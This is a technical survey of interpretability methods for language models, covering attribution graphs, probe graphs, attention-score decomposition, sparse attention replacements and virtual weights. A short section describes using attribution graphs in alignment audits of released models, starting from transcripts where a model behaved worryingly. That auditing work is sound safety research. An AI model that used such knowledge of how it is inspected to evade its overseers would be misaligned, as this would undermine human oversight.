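Annotators labelled the images without knowing which ones had been altered, a precaution that is rare in this field. The search for cases was less controlled. Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 latents and built about 150 graphs, keeping those that led to a testable hypothesis. They chose these before knowing whether the intervention would succeed, so they selected the published cases for interest but not for success. The colour result also held on a related model, FLUX.1[dev], and the effect was in the same direction on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

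### Explaining a linear probe

A model may recognise something without mentioning it. If a prompt quotes a toxic message from a harassment report, the next word may be a harmless "removed", and a graph for that word need not show how the model recognised the message as toxic. Researchers often detect such knowledge with a linear probe, a classifier that takes the inner product of the residual stream with a learned direction $\theta$. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, use the probe's score as the target of the graph:

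$$S_\theta(x) = \theta \cdot x$$

The backward pass then starts from $\theta$ instead of an output token, and the rest of the method stays the same.

For each prompt, Palit and colleagues built one graph for the probe and another for the next token. They then removed the latents that appeared in only one of the two graphs. The table gives the average probe score and the percentage of prompts on which the next token changed.

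| Model and concept | Original score | Probe-only latents removed | Token-only latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 102.52 | 41.28 (0% changed) | 101.82 (100%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, truthfulness | 41.87 | 29.84 (25%) | 41.84 (100%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) |

The two sets of latents clearly do different things for toxicity. The separation is weaker for truthfulness, and in Llama the probe-only latents made no difference to the score. The two computations are also not fully independent. In Gemma, removing the latents that both toxicity graphs share lowered the probe score by 66 and changed the next token on 38 per cent of prompts.

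The shape of a graph may also indicate whether the computation behind it is sound. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise incorrect reasoning steps from statistics of pruned graphs, such as the number of nodes, the influence of errors and the density of edges. Palit and colleagues apply the same idea to probes, using 35 statistics of the probe graphs for four concepts to predict the accuracy of the probe at each layer. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true accuracies and explained 84 per cent of their variance. Accurate probes tended to have graphs in which a few nodes held most of the influence.

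This estimate is probably optimistic for new concepts. Each concept and layer has only one data point, and the cross-validation can put neighbouring layers of the same concept in both the training and test sets. A harder test would be to predict probe accuracy for a concept absent from the training data.

### Auditing released models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with attribution graphs in the alignment assessment done for the model's release, alongside sparse autoencoder latents and other interpretability methods. The assessment also drew on many other sources of evidence, including behavioural tests, reviews of training data and reports from pilot use.

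The main difficulty is the length of the text. The acronym and Dallas prompts have about a dozen tokens each, whereas an audit starts from a transcript in which a model has done something worrying. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers look for important latents in the transcript and can then build attribution graphs from them to understand the behaviour more fully. Even a short transcript can have thousands to millions of latent activations, many of which relate to syntax or word choice.

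One experiment reduces this number by averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of the conversation and training an autoencoder on the averages. When Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct answered a number puzzle incorrectly, the most active averaged latent represented wrong answers to such puzzles, while the most active latents of an ordinary autoencoder represented digits and arithmetic. A language model judge rated the averaged latents the better description of the turn 77 per cent of the time. They were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74 per cent accuracy against 95 per cent for ordinary latents, because averaging removes details of the wording. They may therefore be better for deciding which part of a transcript to examine than for tracing how the model produced a particular word.

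## Explaining where the model attends

Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed when they build a graph, so an edge between two tokens shows what information moved between them but not why a head attended from one to the other. They consider their graphs essentially useless on the many prompts where choosing which token to attend to is the main part of the computation.

In one of two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from latents on the first "Sally" to the output, which show only that the word appeared earlier, as did "visiting" and "sad". The graph leaves out why "Sally" is the right choice, which is that it followed "Aunt" the first time. Researchers had already explained this kind of copying, called induction, in small models by studying whole attention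 heads, so here we learn less from the newer method than from the older one.

The other example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. According to the graph, the model answers "B" because a latent for text following "(b)" is active. The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues searched separately and found three latents that fire on correct options. Interventions showed that these latents matter, but the researchers could only guess how they affected attention.

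### Splitting a score into pairs of latents

An attention head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position $t$ and a key vector from the stream at each position $s$ that it can attend to. The attention score is their scaled inner product:

$$S_{ts} = \frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the two vectors. If an autoencoder writes each stream as a sum of latents, a bias and an error, we can multiply out the product. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) does this for the latents and biases. With the errors included, the result is

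$$S_{ts} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(x_t)\, f_j(x_s)\, w_{ij} + \text{terms with a bias or an error}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q d_i)\cdot(W_K d_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Each term in the double sum corresponds to a pair of latents, one at the query position and one at the key position. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the same on every prompt, apart from the effects of normalisation. The weight also depends on the distance between the tokens in models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions.

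In an invented example, the query position is the second "Aunt", where a latent for that word has activation 2. At "Sally", a latent for names of aunts and uncles has activation 3 and a latent for first names has activation 1. Neither of these two latents is active at "sad".

| Query side | Key side | Weight | Score at "Sally" | Score at "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" latent | Aunt's-name latent | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
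| Bias | First-name latent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Aunt" latent | Bias | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 5 | 1 |

The split is exact, but the number of terms grows with the square of the number of active latents. On a 20-token prompt with 70 active latents per token, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would have about 148 million terms in total. Researchers therefore have to choose which heads and positions to examine before listing the terms.

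### From scores to attention weights

A score means little by itself, because the softmax turns the scores for all positions into weights that sum to 1:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{\exp(S_{ts})}{\sum_{r} \exp(S_{tr})}$$

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the attention weights. In the example, the third row of the table adds 1 at both positions, so it doesn't affect their relative weights. If these are the only two positions, the score for "Sally" is 4 higher and its weight is 0.982. The pair of "Aunt" and aunt's-name latents contributes 3 of those 4 units. If the prompt also mentioned an Aunt Mary, the same pair might add 3 at both names, and something else would have to explain why the model attends more to one than the other.

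Ordinary gradients between autoencoder latents take this competition into account because they pass through the softmax. Suppose that $h_s$ is the amount a downstream latent would receive if the head attended only to position $s$. The latent actually receives $\sum_s A_{ts} h_s$, and the derivative with respect to one score is

$$A_{ts}\Big(h_s - \sum_r A_{tr} h_r\Big)$$

Raising a score therefore has an effect only if the token already has some weight and its content differs from the average the head delivers. This derivative measures the change in the downstream latent, so it has the right units for a graph.

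However, the gradient can underestimate large changes where the softmax is nearly flat. Let $h_s$ be 4 for "Sally" and 0 for "sad". Removing the aunt's-name latent lowers the score at "Sally" from 5 to 2 and the weight from 0.982 to 0.731. If what the head copies stays the same, the downstream latent loses 1.00, but the gradient predicts a loss of only 0.21.

The gradient also doesn't show which latents work together, because the derivative with respect to the "Aunt" latent adds up its interactions with everything on the key side. If we multiply gradients of the score by activations, the "Aunt" latent gets 4 units of the score at "Sally", the aunt's-name latent gets 3 and the first-name latent gets 1. These add up to 8 units, although the score is only 5, because the shared term of 3 is counted twice, once for each of its two latents.

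Attributing the attention score shows which pair of latents contributed to it and exactly how much, however flat the softmax is. But it doesn't show whether the other positions received the same contribution, or whether the head copied anything that mattered. So it is best to compare each pair's contributions across positions, and to recompute the softmax when estimating the effect of removing a latent.

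### Scores in GPT-2 small

Ge and colleagues trace attention in two steps. They first hold the attention patterns fixed and find which heads carry information to the output. They then split the important attention scores into contributions from pairs of latents and trace those latents back through earlier layers, repeating this step if they find another important attention score.

In one example, the prompt repeats the word "WebM", and GPT-2 small predicts "M" after the second "Web". An induction head in layer 5 copies the "M". The largest contributions to its attention score come from pairing a latent for "Web" at the current position with latents at the first "M" that indicate the previous token was "Web". The latents at the first "M" come mainly from a head in layer 2 that attends to the previous token, and that head relies on latents that carry information about position.

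The head behind the square-bracket latent has a simpler explanation. It attends to brackets whatever the current token is, mainly because of a bias.

Splitting attention scores can also separate mechanisms that look identical at the level of heads. GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", and also when the sentence starts with "When John and Mary". Both cases involve the same heads but different latents. When "Mary" comes after "and", the model finds it through a latent for a name in that position, and when "Mary" comes first, through a latent for people or things likely to be the main topic. Ge and colleagues call this interpretation non-rigorous, and it rests on a few examples. Their descriptions of the latents could be wrong even though the splits are exact.

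### Adding attention to attribution graphs

Ge and colleagues' approach requires finding the heads that contribute to each edge, which is hard in a transcoder graph because each edge is a sum over many paths. At each layer, a path can go through any of 12 heads or the residual stream, so there are about 370,000 paths through five layers.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, avoid this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each path then passes through at most one head. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge from latent $i$ at position $s$ to latent $j$ at position $t$ is

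$$f_i\, g_j\, A^h_{ts}\, \big(d_j^\top W^h_O W^h_V d_i\big)$$

They call this the head loading. It uses the target's decoder direction $d_j$ instead of the encoder direction in the transcoder formula, because they treat an autoencoder's encoder only as a tool for finding activations. They use the loadings to identify which heads matter, then split those heads' scores into contributions from pairs of latents and list the largest.

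This gives up one advantage of transcoders, because edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only near the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues accept this because the alternatives they tried accumulated more error from layer to layer, and error nodes dominated the graphs.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers found both stages of induction in Haiku. Early heads match a query latent for first names with a key latent for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and so mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", the queries of other heads match keys for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers suppressed the aunt's-name latents on "Sally" only where the chosen heads compute their keys, leaving the information that the heads copy unchanged. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names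 for aunts.

This is strong evidence that the latents direct attention. But the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, possibly because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many.

A single attention score can also combine several independent matches. For example, when the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". A "Mary" latent on the query side matches a key-side latent for the token after "Mary", and query-side latents for names of aunts and uncles match similar latents on the key side. The cross terms between the two matches are weak.

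For the multiple-choice question, the important heads match "correct answer" latents on the key side with a query-side bias and with query-side latents that are active when the model is about to answer such a question. The bias makes the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and the query-side latents strengthen this attention. Weakening the "correct answer" latents on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. This fills the gap in the original graph, but error nodes still hide most of how the model determines that 1945 is correct.

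The clearest case for adding attention to attribution graphs is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", but answers "No" if "yellow" is replaced with "red". In the "yellow" graph, the answer depends on a latent for plausible properties, and in the "red" graph it depends on one for discordant statements. Both latents receive input from similar latents on "banana", so the sources of the edges don't explain the difference.

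Some attention heads respond to whether a colour fits the object. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the colour doesn't. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the concordance heads' attention scores and lowers those of the discordance heads, while "red" has the opposite effect. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

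The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. There was no clear evidence in either case that Haiku first works out the answer and then compares it with the one given.

### What the pairs still leave out

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the latents that attract attention may differ from those whose content the head copies. In the "Aunt Sally" case, the head finds the token through a latent for aunts' names but has to copy the name itself. The paper also notes that an attention score can depend on the balance of many positive and negative pairs, so a rule based on the largest pair may fail when another pair cancels it.

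A token can also attract attention because of information copied to it from another token. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Haiku that attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a seemingly unrelated "a". This pattern would look meaningless without the latents. The largest contribution pairs an Ivory Coast latent with a Zambia latent, which an earlier head had copied to the "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The head seems to respond to places that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

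But the pairs found on individual prompts may not reveal a general rule. Haiku's tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one early head attends from the second part to the first. On each example, the main pair is a latent for "1" and a latent for the other digits, which suggests that the head attends this way for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried all the years in one prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

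Competition between positions remains the largest gap. A head could attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind a higher score. A list of pairs for one position can't show this. Kamath and colleagues compute contributions for all positions, including negative ones, but still have to search by hand for the contributions that keep a head from attending elsewhere.

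### Making attention sparse

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) give every attention weight a gate that is either open or closed, and continue training with a penalty on open gates. The penalty's strength adjusts automatically to keep the model's prediction loss near a target.

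GPT-2 kept only 0.22 per cent of its connections between tokens, while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44 per cent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections. Draye and colleagues also report that attribution graphs became simpler, because fewer heads contribute to each edge.

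These results show that most attention connections are unnecessary for predicting text. But the circuits are those of the retrained model, and the original may use connections that the retrained one doesn't. The method therefore suits someone who can choose which model to deploy better than someone who has to explain an existing one.

### Sparse replacements for attention layers

Several groups have tried to do for attention layers what transcoders do for MLP layers. One reason is that individual heads may be the wrong units to analyze, since a head can perform several unrelated functions and several heads may share one function. Researchers call this attention superposition.

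In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary experiments at Anthropic with multi-token transcoders, whose latents read at one token and write at another. Each latent moves information through its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. Some latents are easy to interpret. One attends to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s.

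When each latent was restricted to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active latents for the same accuracy. This supports the idea that multiple heads work together to perform the same function. But the method takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain them.

To explain the patterns, Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild each head's scores from a list of matched pairs, in which a query latent interacts with only one key latent. This would remove the quadratic growth. They couldn't find a version that reproduced the patterns accurately with few active pairs. About a thousand pairs related to induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others were available. Their best guess is that matching a query to a key usually depends on several dimensions at once.

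Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, keeps those dimensions. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace a layer's heads with thousands of small ones that each read one direction and write one direction. The activation of a small head at position $t$ is

$$z_t = \sum_s A_{ts}\,(w_v \cdot x_s)$$

where $w_v$ is the direction it reads. Only the heads with the largest activations contribute to the output. Each small head has a query and key of the original size, shared with a group of others, so it can learn its own attention pattern. The terms of the sum show how much of the activation came from each token. If a head gives "Sally" a weight of 0.9 and reads a value of 2 there, for example, "Sally" contributes 1.8.

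For Pythia-160M, He and colleagues replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000 small heads, of which 64 are active per token. For Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced 32 heads per layer with about 32,000 small ones, of which 128 are active per token. The replacements have eight times as many parameters as the original layers. In 24 comparisons on Pythia, a language model interpreted the small heads more easily than autoencoder latents in 6, less easily in 3 and about as easily in 15.

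The units can be very specific. On the prompt "36+62=", three small heads in Llama carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Another three heads do the same for 62.

About a quarter of the small heads correspond to several original heads, which He and colleagues take as evidence of superposition. Luger and colleagues say that they still have no confirmed example in a real language model. The two groups may disagree partly about what counts as superposition, because Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are studied together. One of the small heads in Pythia, which copies "you", is split almost equally between two original heads, but both are recognisable induction heads. Luger and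 colleagues also point out that a head that copies any word may be a single mechanism, even though Lorsa splits it into many units because each unit can write only one direction.

### Replacing MLP and attention layers together

With transcoders for the MLP layers and Lorsa for the attention layers, every layer has sparse units. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies both to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Three chess players rated how consistently each kind of unit responds, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder latents averaged 4.15, Lorsa units 3.73 and the original neurons 2.05. The players didn't see which squares the Lorsa units attended to, which probably lowered the Lorsa average.

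Lin and colleagues find edges by intervention instead of gradients. They remove one unit's output, rerun the model and measure the percentage change in each later unit. The attention patterns can change in the rerun, so the edges include effects that a graph with frozen attention patterns would miss. But an edge doesn't show whether the removed unit changed where a later unit attends or what it copies.

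In one position, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, lower than the 35.8 per cent it gives a pawn capture. The graph shows attention units carrying information about the squares White's bishop controls, which the checkmate depends on. Lin and colleagues attribute the checkmate's low probability to the network giving too much weight to a defensive role of the pawn on g2.

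A similar tool now exists for language models. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can generate graphs with both kinds of unit for Qwen3-1.7B. OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University, developed the replacement and calls it a complete replacement model. When a user selects an attention unit, the site lists the latents and pairs of latents that contribute most to its attention score.

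Those pairs explain the replacement unit's attention, which may differ from the original heads' attention. He and colleagues train Lorsa only to match a layer's output, and found that its queries and keys are not simply copies of the originals. For example, if two earlier tokens carry the same information, a unit could read it from one while the original head reads it from the other, and the training loss would be the same. Checking this requires changing the latents in a pair and measuring whether the original heads shift their attention as predicted.

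## Connections that hold across prompts

Gradients and attribution graphs describe one input at a time. The graph for "The teachers" may show a plural-noun latent driving a plural-verb latent, but for another prompt the same two latents may be connected more weakly or not at all. A general account of how a model handles plurals needs connections that hold across many inputs.

### Averaging over data

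The obvious approach is to average the edge between two latents over many prompts. This requires no new training but takes a lot of computation. In GPT-2 small, one pair of layers needed 1,400 backward passes for a 20-token prompt, so a million tokens of such prompts would need 70 million. Many pairs of latents would still have almost no data. If two unrelated latents each fire on one token in 10,000, they fire together about once in 100 million tokens.

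An average also doesn't show how often a connection matters. An edge of 1.2 on one prompt in ten and zero on the rest has the same mean as an edge of 0.12 on every prompt. Averaging within a single task makes the result easier to interpret, but the result then describes only that task.

### Virtual weights

With transcoders, part of each edge is the same on every prompt, so researchers can read it from the weights without running the model. For a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight from a source latent $s$ to a later target latent $t$ is

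$$V_{st} = e_t \cdot \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}$$

The sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads the stream. Multiplying the virtual weight by the source's activation on a prompt gives the direct part of the edge.

A virtual weight covers only the route through the residual stream at a single token position. Attention heads also have fixed weights, of the form $e_t^\top W_O W_V d_s$, but the attention pattern scales them on each prompt. A general account of the routes through attention heads would also have to explain where each head attends.

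### Interference

The largest virtual weights are often hard to make sense of. In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues examined a latent that promotes the names of games. Many of its strongest connections were to latents with no clear relation to games.

Millions of latents share at most a few thousand dimensions in the residual stream, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. As a result, nearly every pair has a nonzero virtual weight, even if the two latents never fire together. Researchers use the term "interference weights" for the connections that serve no function in the model.

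Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study this in tiny networks that compress many features into a few dimensions and then recover them. For example, a network that has to copy five features through two dimensions can space their directions evenly, like the points of a pentagon. Each feature then has a weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two. Five of the 25 weights do the copying, and the other 20 are interference. The network can tolerate this interference if few features are active at once, because a negative bias and a ReLU remove the small unwanted signals.

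In this example, a size threshold would separate the useful weights from the rest. But in a toy network with a more complicated task, the two kinds overlapped in size, and they seem to overlap in language models too. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents from their 18-layer model and checked all their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a substantial proportion joined latents that never fired together. Some of those pairs may fire together on other text, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence of interference.

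### Weighting by joint activity

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two latents fire together. Ameisen and colleagues give two versions. Expected residual attribution (ERA) averages the source's activation $a_s$ over all tokens, counting it as zero wherever the target is inactive:

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[a_t > 0]\, a_s\big]\, V_{st}$$

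The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have unclear meanings:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

Suppose the virtual weight is 0.5 and the two latents have these activations on four tokens:

| Token | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
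| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 |

For ERA, the average is $(2 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.5$, which gives $1.5 \cdot 0.5 = 0.75$. For TWERA, the ratio is $(8 + 4)/(4 + 1 + 5) = 1.2$, which gives 0.6. TWERA is lower because the source was most active when the target was weak. If we add 96 tokens on which neither latent fires, ERA falls to 0.03 but TWERA stays at 0.6. ERA therefore favours common connections, while TWERA measures how much the source contributes when the target is active.

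Both scores are zero for latents that never fire together, however large the virtual weight. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game latent's connections by TWERA, many unrelated latents dropped out of the top ranks, while one for ultimate frisbee remained. But TWERA gave high scores to some connections with tiny virtual weights, so the ranking depends heavily on which latents fire together, not only on how they are connected.

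Inhibition is a more serious problem. Suppose a target would have a preactivation of 4, but a source with activation 2 and a virtual weight of −3 lowers it to −2, which keeps the target off. If this happens whenever the source is active, the two never fire together and both scores are zero. The scores therefore understate a connection more when one latent suppresses the other more reliably.

Neither score measures whether a connection improves the model's predictions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a later study from Anthropic, tests this directly in a one-layer transformer. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* defines a weight's helpfulness as the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed. It also defines effectiveness, an estimate of how much removing the weight changes the output probabilities:

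$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ contains the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance is weighted by the model's output probabilities $p$. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3 gives a value of 0.42. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 gives only 0.0002, because the token remains very unlikely.

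In one case, the model has to finish "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only do harm, though its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moves "E", the correct ending, to second place.

The study expands the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.1. Most of the interference therefore seems easy to remove, but the remaining useful weights still outnumber the original parameters. Some effective weights were also harmful, and reading weights one at a time can be misleading. For example, a latent that fires on line breaks has its largest positive input weights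 from token positions, but input arriving through attention cancels most of the variation in the position input, so the sum is nearly constant.

ERA and TWERA usually give results similar to effectiveness, so better scores of this kind may not help much. Testing the helpfulness of every weight in a large model is impractical because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents. Olah and colleagues suggest testing a small sample of weights to check the scores that take less compute.

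### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

Interference is also less of a problem if researchers study only latents that fire in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues did this for sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. There are only 10,000 such sums, so they could run every one and plot which sums make each latent fire. A latent that depends on the total appears as diagonal stripes, and one that depends on the last digits appears as a regular grid.

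The analysis began with an attribution graph for one prompt, "calc: 36+59=". Early latents represent each number, its last digit and its approximate size. The model combines this information along several parallel paths. On one path, a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates latents for sums that end in 5. Other paths use the approximate sizes to activate latents for sums near 92. Both kinds of information then feed latents for sums ending in 95, and the model answers "95". Neither kind is enough alone, but together they identify 95 as the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

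The latents that recognise a pair of inputs, such as a 6 and a 9, work like entries in a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step. If attention patterns are fixed, a latent at the "=" token adds separate contributions from the two numbers, so its preactivation $p$ satisfies

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

If a latent fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left side are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the latent also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A latent for "the sum is 5" therefore can't be computed directly from the two numbers. A lookup-table latent can, because it only has to fire for one combination. For instance, if each matching digit contributes 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the latent fires only when both digits match. A later latent can then add up the lookup-table latents for every combination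 that gives the same result.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activations of one group of latents at a time. Reversing the last-digit latents for either number suppressed the last-digit path but left the path for approximate size mostly intact. Reversing the latents for approximate size had the opposite effect. Suppressing the latents for the 6 in 36 made Haiku answer "98", which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the latents for the 9 in 59 gave "91", although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the exact wrong answers may not mean much. Suppressing the lookup-table latents for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, and suppressing the latents for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely.

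Ameisen and colleagues then looked for the same structure across all 10,000 sums. They kept the latents that were active on at least 10 sums and computed the virtual weights between them. Most of the connections now made sense. Latents for sums ending in 5 receive input from the lookup-table latents for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. Many latents also directly promote answers with a particular last digit or approximate size. Almost no latents represent the complete answer until the last few layers.

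Nikankin and colleagues had found similar collections of partial rules by studying neurons, so the result probably doesn't depend on the transcoder. The 18-layer model uses similar but less precise latents and answers 98.6 per cent of the sums correctly, compared with 100 per cent for Haiku.

Addition is an unusually easy case because researchers can test a latent on every possible input. Even here, Ameisen and colleagues made mistakes when they labelled latents based on ordinary text. They labelled a lookup-table latent for 6 and 9 as a latent for sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next. Outside arithmetic, they had some success with latents for harmful requests, which receive input from latents for particular kinds of harm. But they found most general connections difficult to understand.

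### Penalising gradients during training

Instead of filtering out weak connections afterwards, researchers can train the latents to have fewer of them. Farnik and colleagues do this with Jacobian sparse autoencoders, a pair of TopK autoencoders trained together on an MLP layer's input $x$ and output $y$. The loss adds a penalty on the gradients between them:

$$\text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial f_i}\right|$$

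The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each side has $k$ active latents, so at most $k^2$ gradients are nonzero, or 1,024 per token when $k = 32$.

For an MLP of the kind GPT-2 uses, all of these gradients come from one product:

$$J_{\text{active}} = E_{\text{active}}\, W_2\, \text{diag}\big(\phi'(z)\big)\, W_1\, D_{\text{active}}$$

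$D_{\text{active}}$ holds the decoder directions of the active input latents, and $E_{\text{active}}$ holds the encoder directions of the active output latents. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's weight matrices, and $\phi'(z)$ gives the slope of each neuron's activation function. This formula makes training computationally practical. Farnik and colleagues found that training was unstable when they passed the first autoencoder's reconstruction through the MLP to train the second, so they trained the second on the true MLP output.

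The penalty greatly reduced the number of large gradients. For Pythia-410M, $\lambda = 0.5$ gave much sparser connections with only a slight loss of accuracy, and the latents were about as easy to interpret as ordinary ones. Higher values damaged the reconstruction, almost entirely in the output autoencoder. The penalty could have shrunk all the gradients equally without making the connections sparser. Farnik and colleagues checked this by comparing measures that depend on the whole set of gradients with measures that depend mostly on the largest. The gradients did become slightly smaller, but most of the change came from increased sparsity.

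Repeating the experiment on models with random weights produced much less sparse connections, and the penalty helped less. This suggests that the sparse connections reflect something the model learned, not just the autoencoders' training.

The penalty applies to each token separately, so it doesn't guarantee that the same connections matter for every token. But the strength of each connection seems fairly stable. In Pythia-410M, the median size of a pair's average gradient was 0.00068, and the median standard deviation across tokens was 0.00020. However, half of the pairs fired together six times or fewer in 10,000 documents, so these figures are weak evidence about rare contexts.

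Some connections are also less informative than they look. One of the strongest connections is between two latents that both fire just before "'t" in words such as "didn't". The gradient shows that the MLP layer preserves or strengthens this information, but not what else the layer computes. The method covers only one MLP layer at a time, so it can't yet produce a circuit for a whole model.

### Sparsely connected transcoders

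A sparsely connected cross-layer transcoder sets most virtual weights to exactly zero. It learns a mask $M$ whose entries are 0 or 1, and computes each latent from its remaining connections:

$$\tilde{a}_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_s M_{st}\, V_{st}\, \tilde{a}_s\Big)$$

In practice, the formula also includes biases and connections through attention, which the method handles with additional autoencoders and the original model's attention patterns. The method penalises open connections during training and trains the masked network to reproduce the model's attention and MLP outputs. It also trains the same latents without a mask on the model's true activations, because errors in early layers would otherwise disrupt later layers.

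The mask is the same for every prompt, so two latents are either always connected or never connected. The mask can keep inhibitory connections because training selects connections by their effect on reconstruction rather than by how often the latents fire together.

In an early experiment on Pythia-70M, reconstruction improved as the number of connections increased, and many connections made sense in a version with about 100 per latent. But a latent with 100 inputs is still hard to understand, and a large share of latents never fired. Narrow latents are another obstacle. If the dictionary has separate latents for elephants, lizards and cats, a later latent for animals needs a connection to each. Memory is also a problem, as it is with any mask over edges.

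*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) avoids replacement layers, on the grounds that circuits built from a learned dictionary may partly reflect the dictionary. It instead trains language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. The resulting circuits belong to these new models, so they can't directly explain an existing one.

### Matching latents without gradients

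Matching similar latents takes less compute than any other way of linking them across layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* compares the decoder direction of a latent in the residual stream with those of latents in the previous residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. If only the residual-stream match is close, the latent was probably there already. If only the MLP or attention match is close, that layer may have created it. If the residual stream and either the MLP or attention output match closely, the MLP or attention layer probably modified an existing latent. Repeating this layer by layer gives a flow graph that traces a concept through the model.

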